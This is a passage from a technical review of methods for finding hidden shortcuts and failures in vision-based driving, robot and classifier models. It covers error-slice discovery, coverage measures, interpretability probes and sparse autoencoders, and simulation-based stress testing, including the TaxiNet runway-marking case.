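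A high precision score can be achieved without any slice discovery. Suppose the test data contain 500 waterbirds on water, of which the classifier gets 2 per cent wrong, and 500 on land, of which it gets 30 per cent wrong. That makes 10 errors on water and 150 on land, so picking misclassified waterbirds at random would give a precision of about 0.94 for the land group.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on Waterbirds, and four, including Domino, scored a perfect 1.00. On NICO++, which ties various objects to their surroundings, Domino scored only 0.24 to 0.27. Domino's score on Waterbirds also depends on the set-up. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.53 to 0.72. Its validation data kept the correlation between bird and background, so the known slices were probably much smaller.

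Road scenes pose difficulties that Waterbirds does not test. The background fills much of a Waterbirds picture and has a common name, whereas a reflective strip may take up a few pixels of a frame that also contains cars, signs, shadows and other people. A driving policy may also use several shortcuts at once. Because the policy outputs a path, the engineer has to decide which paths count as errors before software can group them. Unlike researchers who use Waterbirds, an engineer testing a new policy does not know which groups to look for.

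### Grouping errors by named concepts

CB-SLICE, from May 2026, works on *concept bottleneck models*. These models predict concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "water background", and then choose the class from those predictions alone. For each misclassified case, CB-SLICE sets one concept at a time to present or absent and measures how much the class prediction changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect, groups the misclassified cases by the model's confidence in those concepts, and reports the concepts that most affect which group a case belongs to.

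Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods, including *HiBug2* (2025), which labels images with attributes and searches for combinations with many errors. The table gives precision-at-10 for models that learned concepts and classes together:

| Benchmark | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
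| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The method also found a problem in Waterbirds that nobody had planted. One group contained landbirds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94 per cent of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds, so this mistake made the model more likely to classify the landbirds as waterbirds. The model classified about 80 per cent of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its predictions.

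However, CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts and training data labeled for each one. An engineer who left crossing markings off a scenario taxonomy could also leave them off this list. Most driving policies are also not concept bottleneck models. Konforti and colleagues note that engineers can build one on top of an existing network, but this takes further training.

### Errors on single objects

A road image may contain twenty correctly detected cars and one missed cyclist. Methods that label the whole image as right or wrong obscure the missed cyclist. GH-ESD, from December 2025, therefore examines each object separately. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of the images to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and the software keeps a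 condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

To build a benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Three experts defined 21 error slices for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices and to a similar set for image segmentation. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on detection, against 0.63 for HiBug2. It also produced a more manageable list, with 102 candidate slices instead of 3,666. The errors it found included detectors mistaking dumpsters for trucks.

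The benchmark is easier than a real search because the researchers removed unrelated errors by replacing all predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers. Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge. Conditions drawn from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those derived from the images alone. This suggests the method is better at checking familiar difficulties, such as partly hidden objects, than at finding ones nobody would expect.

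The slices can still be useful for repairing a model. Fine-tuning a detector on all training images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. When the researchers gave extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by people, average precision reached 33.6.

### Access to output probabilities only

A buyer or regulator may be able to query a system but not inspect it. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing image classifiers using only their output probabilities, without test data. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of a chosen class. The language model then revises the description based on whether the probability rose or fell, for up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each.

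On Waterbirds, another model then listed what was visible in the high-scoring images. "Branch" was among the most frequent items for landbirds, and "water" was among the most frequent for waterbirds. This fits the known shortcut of classifying birds by their background, but some of the pattern may come from the image generator, which tends to draw ducks on water. A paired test that changed only the background would separate the two explanations.

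Carnemolla and colleagues also used the words to sort the training images into groups and retrain a classifier, which reached 88.6 per cent accuracy on its worst group. That figure is for the retrained classifier, and retraining required the training images, so it is weak evidence of what someone with access only to output probabilities could achieve.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

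In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether discovered slices help people form correct hypotheses. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and showed its results to 15 computer science students. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the network did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were randomly selected errors.

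The researchers then looked for other images that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general. They found enough matching images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
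|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both methods gave significantly more matching images than the random selections did, but only Domino gave a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. Some individual verdicts are uncertain because the researchers accepted as few as 15 matching images, and an accuracy measured on 15 images can have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

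Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the group was easy to describe. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60 per cent of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. For example, suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of all pedestrians, including 30 of 300 people with umbrellas. Software that looks for similar errors could show an engineer 20 of those 30. All 20 pictures would be errors with an umbrella in them, but the detector would miss people with umbrellas no more often than other pedestrians.

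The students also disagreed about what the images in a group had in common. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Engineers who know their own system and data might do better. Some students said they would have liked to try their descriptions on other images.

Later work has not settled how well newer tools help users reach correct conclusions. The user study in *HiBug2* asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred, but did not check whether their conclusions were correct. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and offers a separate tool that tries to find every case matching a description, so that engineers can test the whole group.

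### Testing 200 candidate slices

Searching many slices produces false alarms. Suppose the software proposes 200 slices and the system in fact does equally well in all of them. An engineer who tests each slice at the 5 per cent level should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 to look significantly worse by chance.

Now suppose 5 of the 200 slices are real problems, and the test detects a real problem 80 per cent of the time. The engineer tests all 200 on one dataset, then tests only the flagged slices on fresh data. The expected numbers are:

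| Stage | Harmless slices | Real problems | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 195 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Flagged on the first dataset | 9.8 | 4 | 29% |
| Flagged again on fresh data | 0.5 | 3.2 | 87% |

Retesting the flagged slices on fresh data removes most of the false alarms, but also nearly one real problem on average. It also corrects the estimated error rates, which are too high for many of these slices because they were flagged partly by chance.

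Another option is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the 200 slices would need a p-value below 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and aims to keep the average share of false alarms among accepted slices to 5 per cent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and accepts the first k slices. Zhang and colleagues report that one version of GH-ESD gave stable results under this procedure. Results from their main version need more caution, because it picks the steepest rise in errors over many small sets of objects, and the steepest of many rises is often due to chance.

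Neither correction is enough when the algorithm has used the errors to form the groups. If a detector misses a person in 100 of 1,000 frames, at random, a flexible enough algorithm can assemble a group of 20 misses. At that 10 per cent error rate, the probability of 20 misses in 20 frames chosen beforehand would be 10⁻²⁰. But the algorithm chose these frames because they were misses, so the group is not evidence of a pattern in the errors.

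The engineer therefore needs new cases, selected without looking at the system's output. Domino's groups depend partly on that output, so using the fitted model to sort new cases could just pick out errors again. It is safer to collect every new frame that matches the written description and then calculate the error rate. The new frames should come from different drives, because neighbouring frames from one drive tend to contain the same errors.

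### Shortcuts that have caused no errors

A policy that brakes for stripes and one that brakes for people give identical outputs if the test data contain only people on painted crossings and empty, unpainted roads. Domino uses only the pictures, the correct answers and the outputs, so it cannot tell the two policies apart. Spotlight uses each policy's own hidden layer, so it could start from different embeddings, but it searches for high loss, and neither policy has any on these data. CB-SLICE groups only misclassified cases, and braking for stripes has produced none in these data.

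Methods that search test data for groups of errors may miss a group that contains only a few. d'Eon and colleagues call each group of examples a spotlight and used a minimum size of 2 per cent for images, which is 200 frames in a set of 10,000. If only one of those frames shows a pedestrian in reflective strips, missing that person raises the error rate in the spotlight by half a percentage point. They warn that their method can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues say that such tools could give a false sense of security.

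A few hundred frames of people on unpainted roads would give the software a clear group to find, but more recordings of people on painted crossings would not. UNBOX depends less on existing data because it generates its own images and looks for what raises a probability, whether or not the classifier has made a mistake. It could identify stripes as a candidate even if every recorded test had passed, provided that the generated images included crossings with and without stripes.

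## Examining what the network represents

Engineers with access to a network's internal values can look for shortcuts that have not yet caused any errors. They use this access to measure how much of the network their tests exercise and to find the properties its output depends on.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network is made of simple units, or neurons, each of which combines its inputs into one number, its *activation*. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed judging a test suite by the share of neurons it activates. For a set of neurons N, a suite T and a threshold t, *neuron coverage* is

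NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers count the lines of code that a test suite has run. A fault in a line that never ran cannot show up in the results.

A toy network for the pedestrian crossing has four neurons, and the car brakes if neuron A exceeds 0.5. As before, c is 1 if someone is in the car's path and s is 1 if the road has stripes.

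| Neuron | Computes | Person on stripes | Empty, unpainted road | Person on unpainted road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, s) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | max(0, c) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | max(0, 1 − s) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | max(0, c − s) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With t at 0.5, a suite of only the first two situations activates A, B and C, so coverage is 75 per cent. A test with a person on unpainted road activates D and brings coverage to 100 per cent. It also exposes the fault, because A is 0 and the car drives on. In this case, trying to raise coverage would lead the engineer to the test that is needed.

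But D has no effect on braking, and neuron coverage counts active neurons whether or not they affect the output. If the engineer deletes D, the car drives exactly as before, and the original two tests reach 100 per cent coverage. The coverage figures would also be the same for a network that correctly brakes whenever B exceeds 0.5.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on neuron coverage and related measures. A typical tool alters existing inputs and uses coverage to decide which ones to alter further, on the assumption that more coverage makes finding errors more likely. The survey lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

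Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a reward for activating more neurons to algorithms that alter images to cause errors. Suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and produced predictions that leaned more towards particular classes, so a tool that aims for coverage can make a suite worse.

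### Surprise and distance in latent space

Later measures use the whole pattern of activations in a layer. The pattern is a list of numbers, which engineers treat as a point in the layer's *latent space*. *Surprise adequacy*, from a 2019 paper by Jinhan Kim, Feldt and Yoo, measures how far a test input's point lies from those of the training data. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, give the distance-based version as

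surprise(x) = ‖v(x) − v(x_a)‖ / ‖v(x_a) − v(x_b)‖

Here v(x) is the point for input x, x_a is the nearest training example that the network puts in the same class as x, and x_b is the example nearest to x_a from any other class. If x lies 2 units from x_a, and x_a lies 4 units from x_b, the surprise is 0.5. The engineer then divides the range from 0 to an upper limit U into k equal intervals, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one test. With U at 2 and k at 10, tests with surprises of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.55 fill two of the ten intervals, so coverage is 20 per cent.

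Vekariya and colleagues propose a simpler measure, latent space class dispersion (LSCD). For each class i, they find the centre c_i of its training examples and average the distance from c_i to the class's test examples:

LSCD_i = (1/|s_i|) Σ_j ‖c_i − s_i^(j)‖

The overall score is the average over all classes. It has no maximum, so testers can use it to compare suites but not to show that a suite is complete.

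The researchers compared both measures with the *mutation score*, which is based on how often the original network and deliberately damaged copies of it give different predictions on a suite. They used 129 damaged networks that classified digits, house numbers or traffic signs. LSCD had a correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for surprise coverage, and was on average 36 times faster to compute. However, some suites consisted of images generated to be hard for the network. Such images probably lie far from their class centres and are easily reclassified when the network is damaged, so LSCD's correlation may largely reflect the difference between easy and hard suites.

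Neither measure helps an engineer much with the stripes policy. Suppose its last hidden layer records only whether there is paint, as 1 or 0. An image of a person on unpainted road gets a 0, like the empty, unpainted roads in the training data, so its surprise is zero. LSCD would give this image a large distance, because the right answer is "brake" and all the training examples of braking are at 1. But LSCD needs both the image and its right answer, and an engineer who has those can find the error with an ordinary test.

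Another approach treats the numbers in a generative model's latent space, which encode images, as attributes to combine. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes CIT4DNN, a tool that applies combinatorial coverage to these numbers. This is attractive because nobody has to think of the attributes. But the model learns its encoding from data, so if people and stripes always appear together, one number may represent both.

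Duan and colleagues' method moves an image's code partway towards the code of an image from another class, then decodes the result into a new test image. On five image datasets, it found more changed predictions than earlier tools of this kind. The researchers caution that a changed prediction is a sign of instability, not necessarily an error. Moving the code can also alter several properties of the image at once.

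### Present, used and used wrongly

An engineer who looks inside the stripes policy might make any of three claims about the stripes, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The stripes are present in the activations | A simple classifier can tell from the activations whether the road is painted |
| The policy uses them | Changing that part of the activations changes the planned path |
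| The policy uses them wrongly | The car ignores a person on unpainted road, or stops at an empty crossing |

To test for presence, the engineer collects images with and without stripes, records the activations in one layer and trains a linear classifier, or *probe*, to separate the two groups. The direction v at right angles to the boundary between them is a *concept direction* for stripes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues use such directions to estimate use as well. If h(x) is the layer's activations for image x and f is the braking score computed from them, their measure is the share of images for which

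∇f(h(x)) · v > 0

A share of 0.9 means that a small push in the direction of "stripes" would raise the braking score in 90 per cent of the images. The engineer has to choose the concept and supply examples of it.

A network can represent information that has little effect on its behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs for robots. A probe on each model's late layers identified the category of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told one of the models, π0.5, not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. The effect of language depended on the scene. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of trials on tasks where the objects made the goal clear, but in only 12 per cent where the same scene allowed several goals.

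Gerigk and colleagues found a similar result after retraining robot policies with the adversarial method described earlier. On crossed combinations of task and camera view, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99 per cent to zero and its success rate rose from zero to 48 per cent. Probes could still recover the task from the image features, so the misleading information remained but the policy no longer relied on it.

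To estimate use without running the robot, they measured whether the activations h that lead to the action are closer to those for the instructed task or to those for the misleading view:

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

c_task and c_cue are average activations from ordinary training combinations, the first with the same instruction and the second with the same view. If h is 8 units from c_task and 2 from c_cue, and these are 10 units apart, m is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, which suggests a shortcut. Across 21 combinations of model and view, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate.

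The researchers then stopped the action units from using the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In early layers, information from the image pushed the activations towards the shortcut. In SmolVLA, which had not taken the shortcut, information from the instruction corrected this in later layers. The correction was weak or reversed in shortcut-prone models. Training a policy to attend less to the image was less reliable, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of trials.

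An intervention can also prove that a network uses a property without proving that it uses it wrongly. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into two late layers while the model attempted another task in another scene. In simulation, the movement was closer to that of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of cases. On a real arm, they then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

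The experiment shows that the late layers control where the arm goes. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the policy normally ignores where the object is and replays movements tied to fixed positions. That conclusion would explain why such models fail when objects move, but activations recorded with an object in one place would encode that place even if the policy had located the object correctly. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

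### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* divides the output among the parts of the input. One family of methods starts from the output score and works backwards through the network. At each layer, a unit with activation z_i and weight w_i receives

R_i = (z_i w_i / Σ_j z_j w_j) × R_out

where R_out is the amount to be shared out. If two units contribute 8 and 2 to a braking score of 10, they receive 8 and 2, and the method then divides each amount among the units of the layer before. When it reaches the pixels, the result is a heat map of the image.

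*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied such maps to an image classifier. In about a fifth of the horse pictures, the maps highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source, which the classifier had learned to associate with horses. When the researchers pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it "horse". Because there were too many maps to study one by one, the researchers also used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. The maps that highlighted the source text formed their own group. A search for groups of errors would have missed this problem because the classifier had labelled those pictures correctly.

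The tag was easy to spot because it was in a corner, away from the horse. A person on a crossing stands on the stripes, so a map that highlights that area may not show whether the person or the stripes matter to the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) lists further problems with maps for driving policies. Lighting, weather and hue have no particular location to highlight, and the policy may be relying on an input other than the camera, such as the car's speed. In one policy, GTRS, the network's structure also produced high values in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

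### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* can propose properties without a list of concepts. Single neurons usually respond to a mixture of unrelated things, partly because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons. The autoencoder therefore rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list of numbers α_i, nearly all of them zero:

α(x) = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = b′ + Σ_i α_i(x) u_i

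Each u_i is a direction of length 1, and engineers call it a *feature*. Training chooses W, b, b′ and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i(x)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂, and the second rewards using few features. Some versions drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. An engineer can name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, then change its value while the policy runs and observe the effect.

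In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined the features of a small driving planner that uses one camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction. They ran 9,000 images with six combinations of past motion and route instruction. About two thirds of the variation in the features came from those two inputs alone. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent directly and contributed to another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each input.

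They then edited images, for example by turning a green light red, and noted which features changed. In a separate test, they amplified those features and measured braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. The strength of a feature's response to a red light therefore explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. An engineer could not safely infer a feature's effect on the plan from its response to the image.

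Motzkus and Bernhard examined policies that give each candidate path separate scores for things like collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. They measured the effect of feature i on score h by setting the feature to its average value:

I = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i set to its average)|

Intervening on features that were active when another car was close ahead affected every score in GTRS, including the one for traffic lights. This supports the claim that the traffic-light score uses these features. The researchers' explanation, which comes from the data rather than the intervention, is that a car close ahead often appears with a junction or a red light in the recordings. An engineer could test the policy at a red light with no car ahead to find out whether this reliance causes wrong decisions.

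Motzkus and Bernhard also report that suppressing features linked to faulty behaviour improved scores for collision avoidance, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. Suppression has to be selective, though, because the same "car ahead" features had a stronger effect on the collision scores for paths that would hit that car, as they should in a good policy. The researchers therefore suggest changing which features affect which score.

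Results on robot arms are also mixed. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named a feature only if the named condition was true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature was active, including in episodes not used to choose the name. For OpenVLA, they fixed features for 14 kinds of movement at high values. In 12 cases, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. But when they did the same to a π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 per cent. The name correctly described when the feature was active but was misleading about its effect.

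A feature may also seem unused because others carry the same information. When Grant and colleagues removed one feature at a time, success did not change in 28 to 92 per cent of combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. An autoencoder can also reproduce activations closely but lose information the policy needs. One that averaged π0.5's activations over a planned sequence of movements reproduced more than 95 per cent of their variation, but when the researchers ran the policy on its output, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

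### Properties that nobody suspects

Researchers usually demonstrate these methods on properties they already have in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help a user who does not know what to look for. They planted spurious features in image collections, trained classifiers that verifiably relied on them, and tested attribution maps, concept directions and a method that ranks training examples by influence. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know about the planted feature, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also make a classifier appear to rely on a spurious feature when it did not.

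In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues split a network's activations for each class into a few main directions, and people looked at the images that scored highest on each one. This uncovered spurious features that no one had planted, such as bird feeders for the class "hummingbird". The researchers then collected pictures of feeders without birds, and the network still classified them as hummingbirds. The method works only if a person can recognise what the images have in common, so it would probably work less well for blur or image compression.

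Automatic naming has the same problem as the scenario taxonomy. Ahmed and colleagues fixed their list of concepts before examining any activations, and their failure monitor uses only features that match the list. The monitor detected failures well in several simulated tests, but its written diagnoses identified the correct type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. The researchers attribute this to which phases of the task their concepts cover. If an autoencoder had a feature for reflective strips and the list did not include clothing, the feature would go unnamed or be named after something that often appears with the strips.

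An autoencoder can also merge properties that always occur together. Suppose a network represents a person and stripes as two perpendicular unit vectors, and neither appears in the recordings without the other. Two separate features would each have a value of 1, giving a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal reproduces the same activations with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours the merged feature. An engineer might name it "pedestrian" and find that raising it makes the car brake, even though the policy responds only to the stripes.

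## Searching for failures in closed-loop simulation

Engineers run a policy in a simulator to find out how it behaves over a whole drive and look for situations where it fails. This method, called *search-based testing*, needs a simulator, a scenario with parameters that software can change, a measure of how dangerous each run was, and an optimiser that uses the results to choose the next run.

### From random trials to guided search

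Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call everything that the tester controls a disturbance, x. At the pedestrian crossing, x could be the pedestrian's speed and direction at each moment. The simulator turns x into a record of the run, f(x). If ψ is the safety requirement, *falsification* means finding any

x such that f(x) violates ψ

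Choosing x at random is slow when failures are rare. If one random run in 10,000 ends in a collision, the engineer needs 10,000 runs on average to find one. A cost function c(x) speeds up the search by measuring how close each passing run came to failure. For collisions, a common choice is the smallest distance between the car and the other road user. If the car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres in one run and 0.4 metres in another, the optimiser can try small changes to the second run.

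*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop on the planner of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The planner sorts situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light. The researchers extracted 80 possible transitions between these types from the planner's code and combined them with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles. For each starting scenario, their software made altered copies, ran them, kept those that scored worst for safety and altered those again. A run failed if the car crashed, got stuck or did not complete its route.

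In 20,635 tests the software found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four of these, and the failures disappeared. The planner's readable structure helped. An end-to-end policy has no list of situations to extract from its code, and engineers usually have to repair it by retraining.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification accepts any failure, including one in which the pedestrian sprints into the side of the car. Engineers often want the most likely failure instead. If p(x) is the probability of disturbance x in ordinary traffic, they look for the x with the largest p(x) among those that violate ψ.

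*Adaptive stress testing* does this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, describe the loop. At each step, the software chooses an action a for the environment, such as a change in the pedestrian's movement. The simulator carries it out, lets the car respond, and returns the probability of the action and whether a failure has occurred. Without its optional terms, the reward is:

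- 0 when a failure occurs
- −α if time runs out without a failure, where α is a large number
- log P(a) at every other step

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one gets the highest total. Suppose the three actions before one collision had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the three before another had probabilities of 0.2 each. The products are 0.025 and 0.008, and the totals are −3.7 and −4.8, so the software ranks the first run higher. With α at 100,000, it ranks both above a run without a collision.

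In the crossing example, the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, and the testing software controls both the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensors. An optional term penalises runs according to how far apart the car and pedestrian are at the end, so the software learns to bring them together before it has found any collision.

Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one, which limits the probability of each failure but not their total. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, thousands of others could be nearly as likely. The method also needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and it can settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024)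 similarly criticises falsification methods for tending to converge on one failure without exploring the rest.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

A search that favours dangerous runs finds far more failures than ordinary driving would, so the share of runs that fail does not estimate the risk on the road. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. The engineer draws disturbances from a distribution q that makes danger common, then weights each failure by how much rarer it would be under the realistic distribution p:

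P_fail ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)], summed over the runs that fail

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one encounter in 10,000, and the car hits 10 per cent of these pedestrians and has no other collisions. The true collision rate is 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no collision. If the engineer makes the pedestrian run out in half of the 1,000 runs, about 50 end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

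The hard part is choosing q. One approach is the *cross-entropy method*, which *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) mentions among earlier work. Software runs a batch of tests, keeps those closest to failure, fits a new q to them and repeats. The estimate omits any kind of failure that q never produces. It also depends on p. If pedestrians run out ten times as often as the engineer assumed, the real collision rate is ten times the estimate.

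Software that successfully estimates the distribution of failures also achieves the goals of the other two approaches. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains that the software has to find failures to estimate their distribution, and can then identify the most likely one.

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling. Most moments of driving are uneventful and teach the software little about danger, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together. The simulated vehicles learned when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and the researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.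 The study varied how other vehicles moved, so this speedup would not help an engineer test a policy's dependence on road markings.

### TaxiNet and the runway marking

TaxiNet is a network that helps a small aircraft to follow the centreline of a runway, and it provides one of the clearest examples of a search that exposed an unlisted visual property. From an image taken by a camera on the right wing, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, p̂, and how far its heading is off, θ̂. A simple controller then sets the rate of turn:

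u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) tested a vision-based controller in the flight simulator X-Plane, with the aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The controller failed if the aircraft got 10 metres or more from the centreline, which took it off the runway.

Their method, *reachability analysis*, computes every starting state from which the aircraft will leave the runway. A state here consists of the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading. Let l be the aircraft's current margin, 10 metres minus its distance from the centreline. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that the aircraft will have from then on:

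V(x) = min over time of l

The aircraft leaves the runway if V is zero or less. Software can compute V backwards in time, because V is the smaller of the current margin and V a moment later. Suppose the aircraft is 9.5 metres to the right of the centreline and heading 10 degrees outwards. Unless it turns, it will move 0.87 metres further out in the next second and leave the runway. This state therefore belongs to the failure set, as does any state from which the controller steers the aircraft into it.

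The researchers divided the states into a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points, rendered the camera image at each point and recorded the controller's response. They then computed V across the grid. The whole process took about 6.5 hours, whereas they estimated that simulating a full run from every point would take about 67 days. They also computed the failure set for a hypothetical network that makes no errors. If a state appears only in TaxiNet's failure set, vision errors caused the failure, because the error-free network would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

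The failure set was unusually large for aircraft that started 110 metres along the runway, to the right of the centreline and with a particular heading. The researchers saw in the images from one of these runs that TaxiNet had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. The aircraft followed the marking off the runway. When the researchers covered it with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully from the same start.

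At night the failure set in this region was smaller, apparently because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. To check this, the researchers pasted the morning version of the marking into the night image and gradually darkened it. The error in the estimated position fell as the marking got darker. Pasting in the patch might have affected the network in some other way, but together with the smaller failure set at night, this result is strong evidence that the marking caused the error. The two results don't show which feature of the marking misled TaxiNet, though a network that follows any pale line would behave like this.

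An engineer who had listed "night" as a difficult condition would have expected the opposite result. Darkness did cause failures elsewhere. At night, TaxiNet could not detect the centreline 190 metres along the runway and steered the aircraft off, but it succeeded from the same starting point in the morning.

The search found the problem even though runway markings were not among its parameters, because the simulated runway had a marking and the aircraft's position along the runway varied, so the aircraft encountered the marking. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with a wheeled robot that navigates an office by camera. The robot drove into one particular wall, and when the researchers recoloured the wall, the network planned a more feasible path. In both cases, people still had to study the images to find the cause.

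The comparison with random search is less one-sided than the 67 days make it seem, because random simulation took an average of 145 runs to hit the marking failure once, or less than 15 minutes at about 6 seconds per run. However, an engineer who saw only that run might not have recognised the failure as a distinct problem, whereas the full map showed a cluster of failures in one place. Mapping takes more computation when there are more variables. The robot's state had five dimensions instead of three, so its map took 24 million grid points and about 6.5 days.

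### Prediction error is a poor guide to failure

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid with a network that estimates V so that they could include more conditions. They covered morning, evening and night, clear and overcast skies, and five runways. Cloud made little difference, probably because TaxiNet averages and shrinks each image before using it.

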